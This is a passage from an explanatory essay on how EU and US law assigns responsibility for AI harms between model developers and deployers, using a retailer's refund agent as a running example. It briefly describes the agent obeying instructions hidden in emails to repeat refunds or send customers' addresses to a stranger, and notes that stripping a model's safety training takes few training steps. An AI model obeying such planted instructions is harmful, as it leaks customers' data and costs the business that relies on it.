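- publish a summary of the content used for training

The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the Commission is reviewing this threshold. The provider must then also test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Kierans and colleagues point out that these duties depend on the model's capabilities, regardless of its intended use. They can therefore apply before the model has any deployers.

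The Act requires developers to give companies that build on a model information that gives them a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. This information must include matters such as the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, input formats and licence. The Act does not specifically require the developer to disclose how often the model obeys instructions hidden in an email, which is what the retailer most needs to know. The developer can also withhold trade secrets.

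According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2026.

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The second set of duties depends on what a system is for. The Act classes systems as high-risk if they do certain sensitive tasks, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. High-risk systems also include AI used in regulated products such as medical devices, for example as a safety component.

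The provider of a high-risk system has most of the legal duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep logs, and ensure that the system is accurate and secure and that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider must assess whether it meets these requirements, and it must monitor the system once it is in use. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, and watch for problems.

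None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on intimate images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
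| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. For a system built on a language model, switching to a new version of the model might count as a significant change, so some exemptions could be short.

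The refund agent is not high-risk, because paying refunds is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a company that puts its own brand on a chatbot counts as its provider, so the retailer must still make sure customers know they are writing to a machine. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* gives the maximum fine for breaking these transparency rules as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

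### When a deployer becomes a provider

The European Commission's *Article 25*, the Act's section on supply chains, lists three ways a deployer or another company can take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider. It can put its own name on the system, modify the system substantially, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if the retailer started using its agent to decide which customers may buy on credit, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, even though the weights and most of the software would be the same.

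The original provider then no longer has a provider's duties for that system, but it must help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, this help includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and allowing access for testing. The retailer would have wanted this kind of information for its refund agent.

A provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This is fair to a company that never meant its product to judge credit applications. But the exemption takes only one sentence in the product's terms, so many providers will probably use it. The retailer would then have to rely on a separate rule. Under that rule, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including the model's developer, must agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs to comply with the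 Act.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) explains why such agreements may be hard to make. A company that reaches a model through a cloud service may have no contract with the model's developer. An agent may also choose a web service while working, so the service's owner might not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from the rule, but many free web services are not open-source, and Schnurr considers it an open question whether the rule covers them.

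He also warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk uses, including valuable ones in medicine, if they think they would have to share too much. His project received support from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would prefer lighter duties. The concern is still reasonable, because a search engine's operator cannot negotiate with everyone whose agent might use it.

Oversight is divided too. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, and systems built on them if the same company or group makes both. National authorities supervise most other systems. If the retailer's agent misbehaves, the Commission may investigate the model while a national authority investigates the agent, and each could conclude that the main problem was outside its remit.

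### A ban that names safeguards at both levels

The new EU ban on AI-generated intimate images made without consent treats providers and deployers differently. A provider breaks the rule if it sells a system intended to make such images, or if it sells a system without adequate safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result of using it. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system in order to make them.

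The European Union's examples of safeguards include model-level ones, such as cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, and system-level ones, such as content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Providers can choose among them, but the chosen safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. This flexibility is sensible because a law that required a particular filter might soon be out of date.

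The rule also addresses a problem Narayanan and Kapoor raised about these images, which is that a model has no information about whether the person shown has consented. A company whose system is meant to make realistic intimate images must provide a way to collect and demonstrate that consent, so the information has to come from the system around the model.

### Liability for defective software

The AI Act mostly sets duties in advance. Compensation for injured people comes partly from the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). Member countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability but abandoned it in early 2025.

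The revised directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so the company that develops it can be liable as a manufacturer. Victims have to show that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This depends partly on how the product can foreseeably interact with other products.

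Makers of defective components are also liable. Suppose a care-home robot injures a resident because the language model inside it misread an instruction. If the model was defective, the resident could claim the full amount from either the robot's manufacturer or the model's developer, and leave the two to divide it between themselves. The developer would have a defence if the fault came from the robot's design, for example because the manufacturer had set no limit on the force of the robot's arm.

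It would be very difficult for the resident to prove a defect in a model's weights. A court can therefore order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be right. These rules give developers a reason to keep good records of their tests.

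The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy, the two main harms the refund agent could cause.

### State laws in the United States

California and New York have passed laws about the most advanced models. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027.

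Other state laws apply to particular uses of AI. California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which are designed to meet people's social needs, and excludes bots used only for customer service. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to cover employers that use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion.

| Law | Who must act | Main duties | What it mainly regulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | The organisation |
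| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | The organisation |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Disclose that the chatbot is AI; have a protocol for suicidal users | The system |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendment | Employers using AI | Avoid discriminatory effects; notify workers | The deployer's use of the system |

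The California and New York frontier laws cover companies based on the size of their models, but neither limits how often a model may fail. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to setting such a limit, because it would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments made the act more like California's law, which relies on disclosure.

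Disclosure requirements also have gaps. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes losing control of a model only if this causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it under that part of the definition.

People harmed by AI mostly rely on older law, such as negligence. Kierans and colleagues argue that courts can already use voluntary standards as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. From January 2026, under California's AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that its own conduct was reasonable or that someone else was at fault.

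A company could meet its duties under SB 53 with a framework that accurately describes a weak classifier. The law sets out who must act and sometimes what they must publish, but determining whether a safeguard works still requires experiments and other evidence about the particular system.

### After a wrongful refund

Suppose the refund agent pays the dishonest customer $45 a second time. The retailer bears the loss unless it can recover the money from the customer. It has little chance of recovering the money from the model's developer, because standard contracts usually limit the developer's liability and don't guarantee that every answer will be right. This seems reasonable, because the retailer could have had its software check the payments database.

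If hidden text makes the agent send ten customers' addresses to a stranger, European data protection law applies. The retailer decides why and how to use its customers' data, so it must protect the data properly, and the customers can claim compensation from the retailer if it doesn't. The developer might share the blame if it broke its own duties. But the retailer gave the agent access to other customers' records and could easily have limited that access.

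The agent might also promise a refund that the retailer's policy doesn't allow. In a similar case in 2024, Air Canada's chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but it shows why a deployer can't count on blaming its software.

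### After someone alters an open-weight model

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight image model, removes its safety training, and sells an app that makes intimate images of real people without their consent. Under the EU AI Act, the seller is the provider of a prohibited system. Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited ones. A private customer who uses the app is not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal use, but may be breaking criminal law.

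The original developer's position is less clear. The new ban covers a system that can produce these images "without requiring significant technical modification". Removing safety training changes the weights, but it can take only a few hundred training steps. A court could decide that the change is significant because it removes a safeguard, or insignificant because it is so easy. The second reading would make developers of open-weight models responsible for how easily other people can remove their safeguards.

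Another threshold has a similar weakness. Commission guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. This sensibly exempts a retailer that adjusts a model to sound more polite. But because the threshold doesn't account for danger, it also generally exempts a company that removes a model's safety training, which takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power.

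Product liability covers some of what remains. A company that substantially alters a product becomes liable as its manufacturer, and a company that builds a free model into a commercial product can be liable for defects in it. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If an anonymous seller ran the app, the victim might have nobody to sue.

Kierans and colleagues argue that AI companies should be responsible for harm from their models even when others misuse them. They borrow the principle from nuclear law, which holds operators liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators failed to provide adequate security. The principle makes sense for dangerous knowledge that a developer could have filtered from the training data, because the person altering the model has no wish to prevent the harm. But applying it to every misuse could end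 the release of open-weight models, including those that an honest retailer runs safely with its own limits on use.

### Developers, deployers or both?

The case for making developers responsible is that they can fix a problem once for everybody, know more about their models than anyone else, and can usually afford to pay compensation. Some harms also happen before a model has a deployer, as the attack on Hugging Face did. The best objection is that developers often cannot see how someone is using the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. A developer that had to pay for every harmful use might refuse many honest requests or stop serving small businesses.

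Deployers know their customers and control the permissions, so they can often prevent ordinary harms at the lowest cost. They can also decide not to use AI for a job. But a deployer cannot retrain a rented model or inspect its weights, and may not have enough money to pay for a large accident. A shop with $100,000 in assets can lose only $100,000, whether its AI agent causes $1 million or $1 billion of damage. Insurance could help, but insurers have been asking to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on these requests quickly and to require explicit AI coverage from frontier AI companies that sell to the state.

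Holding both the developer and the deployer responsible fits the many cases in which both need to act, but each may then wait for the other. Suppose a fix would cost either company $60,000 and prevent an expected loss of $100,000. If one company bears the whole loss, it has good reason to pay for the fix. If they split the loss equally, the fix would save each company only $50,000, so neither pays for it. Two large companies could agree to share the cost, but a small shop that accepts a developer's standard terms has little room to negotiate.

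Shared responsibility therefore works better when the law gives each company specific duties. For example, the law could require the model's developer to disclose how the model tends to fail, and the retailer to limit what its agent can do. An injured person should still be able to claim the full amount from either company if both were at fault, as under the Product Liability Directive. This could unfairly make a rich developer pay for a bankrupt retailer's carelessness. But a developer can choose its customers, set conditions and buy insurance, while the injured person may never have heard of either company.
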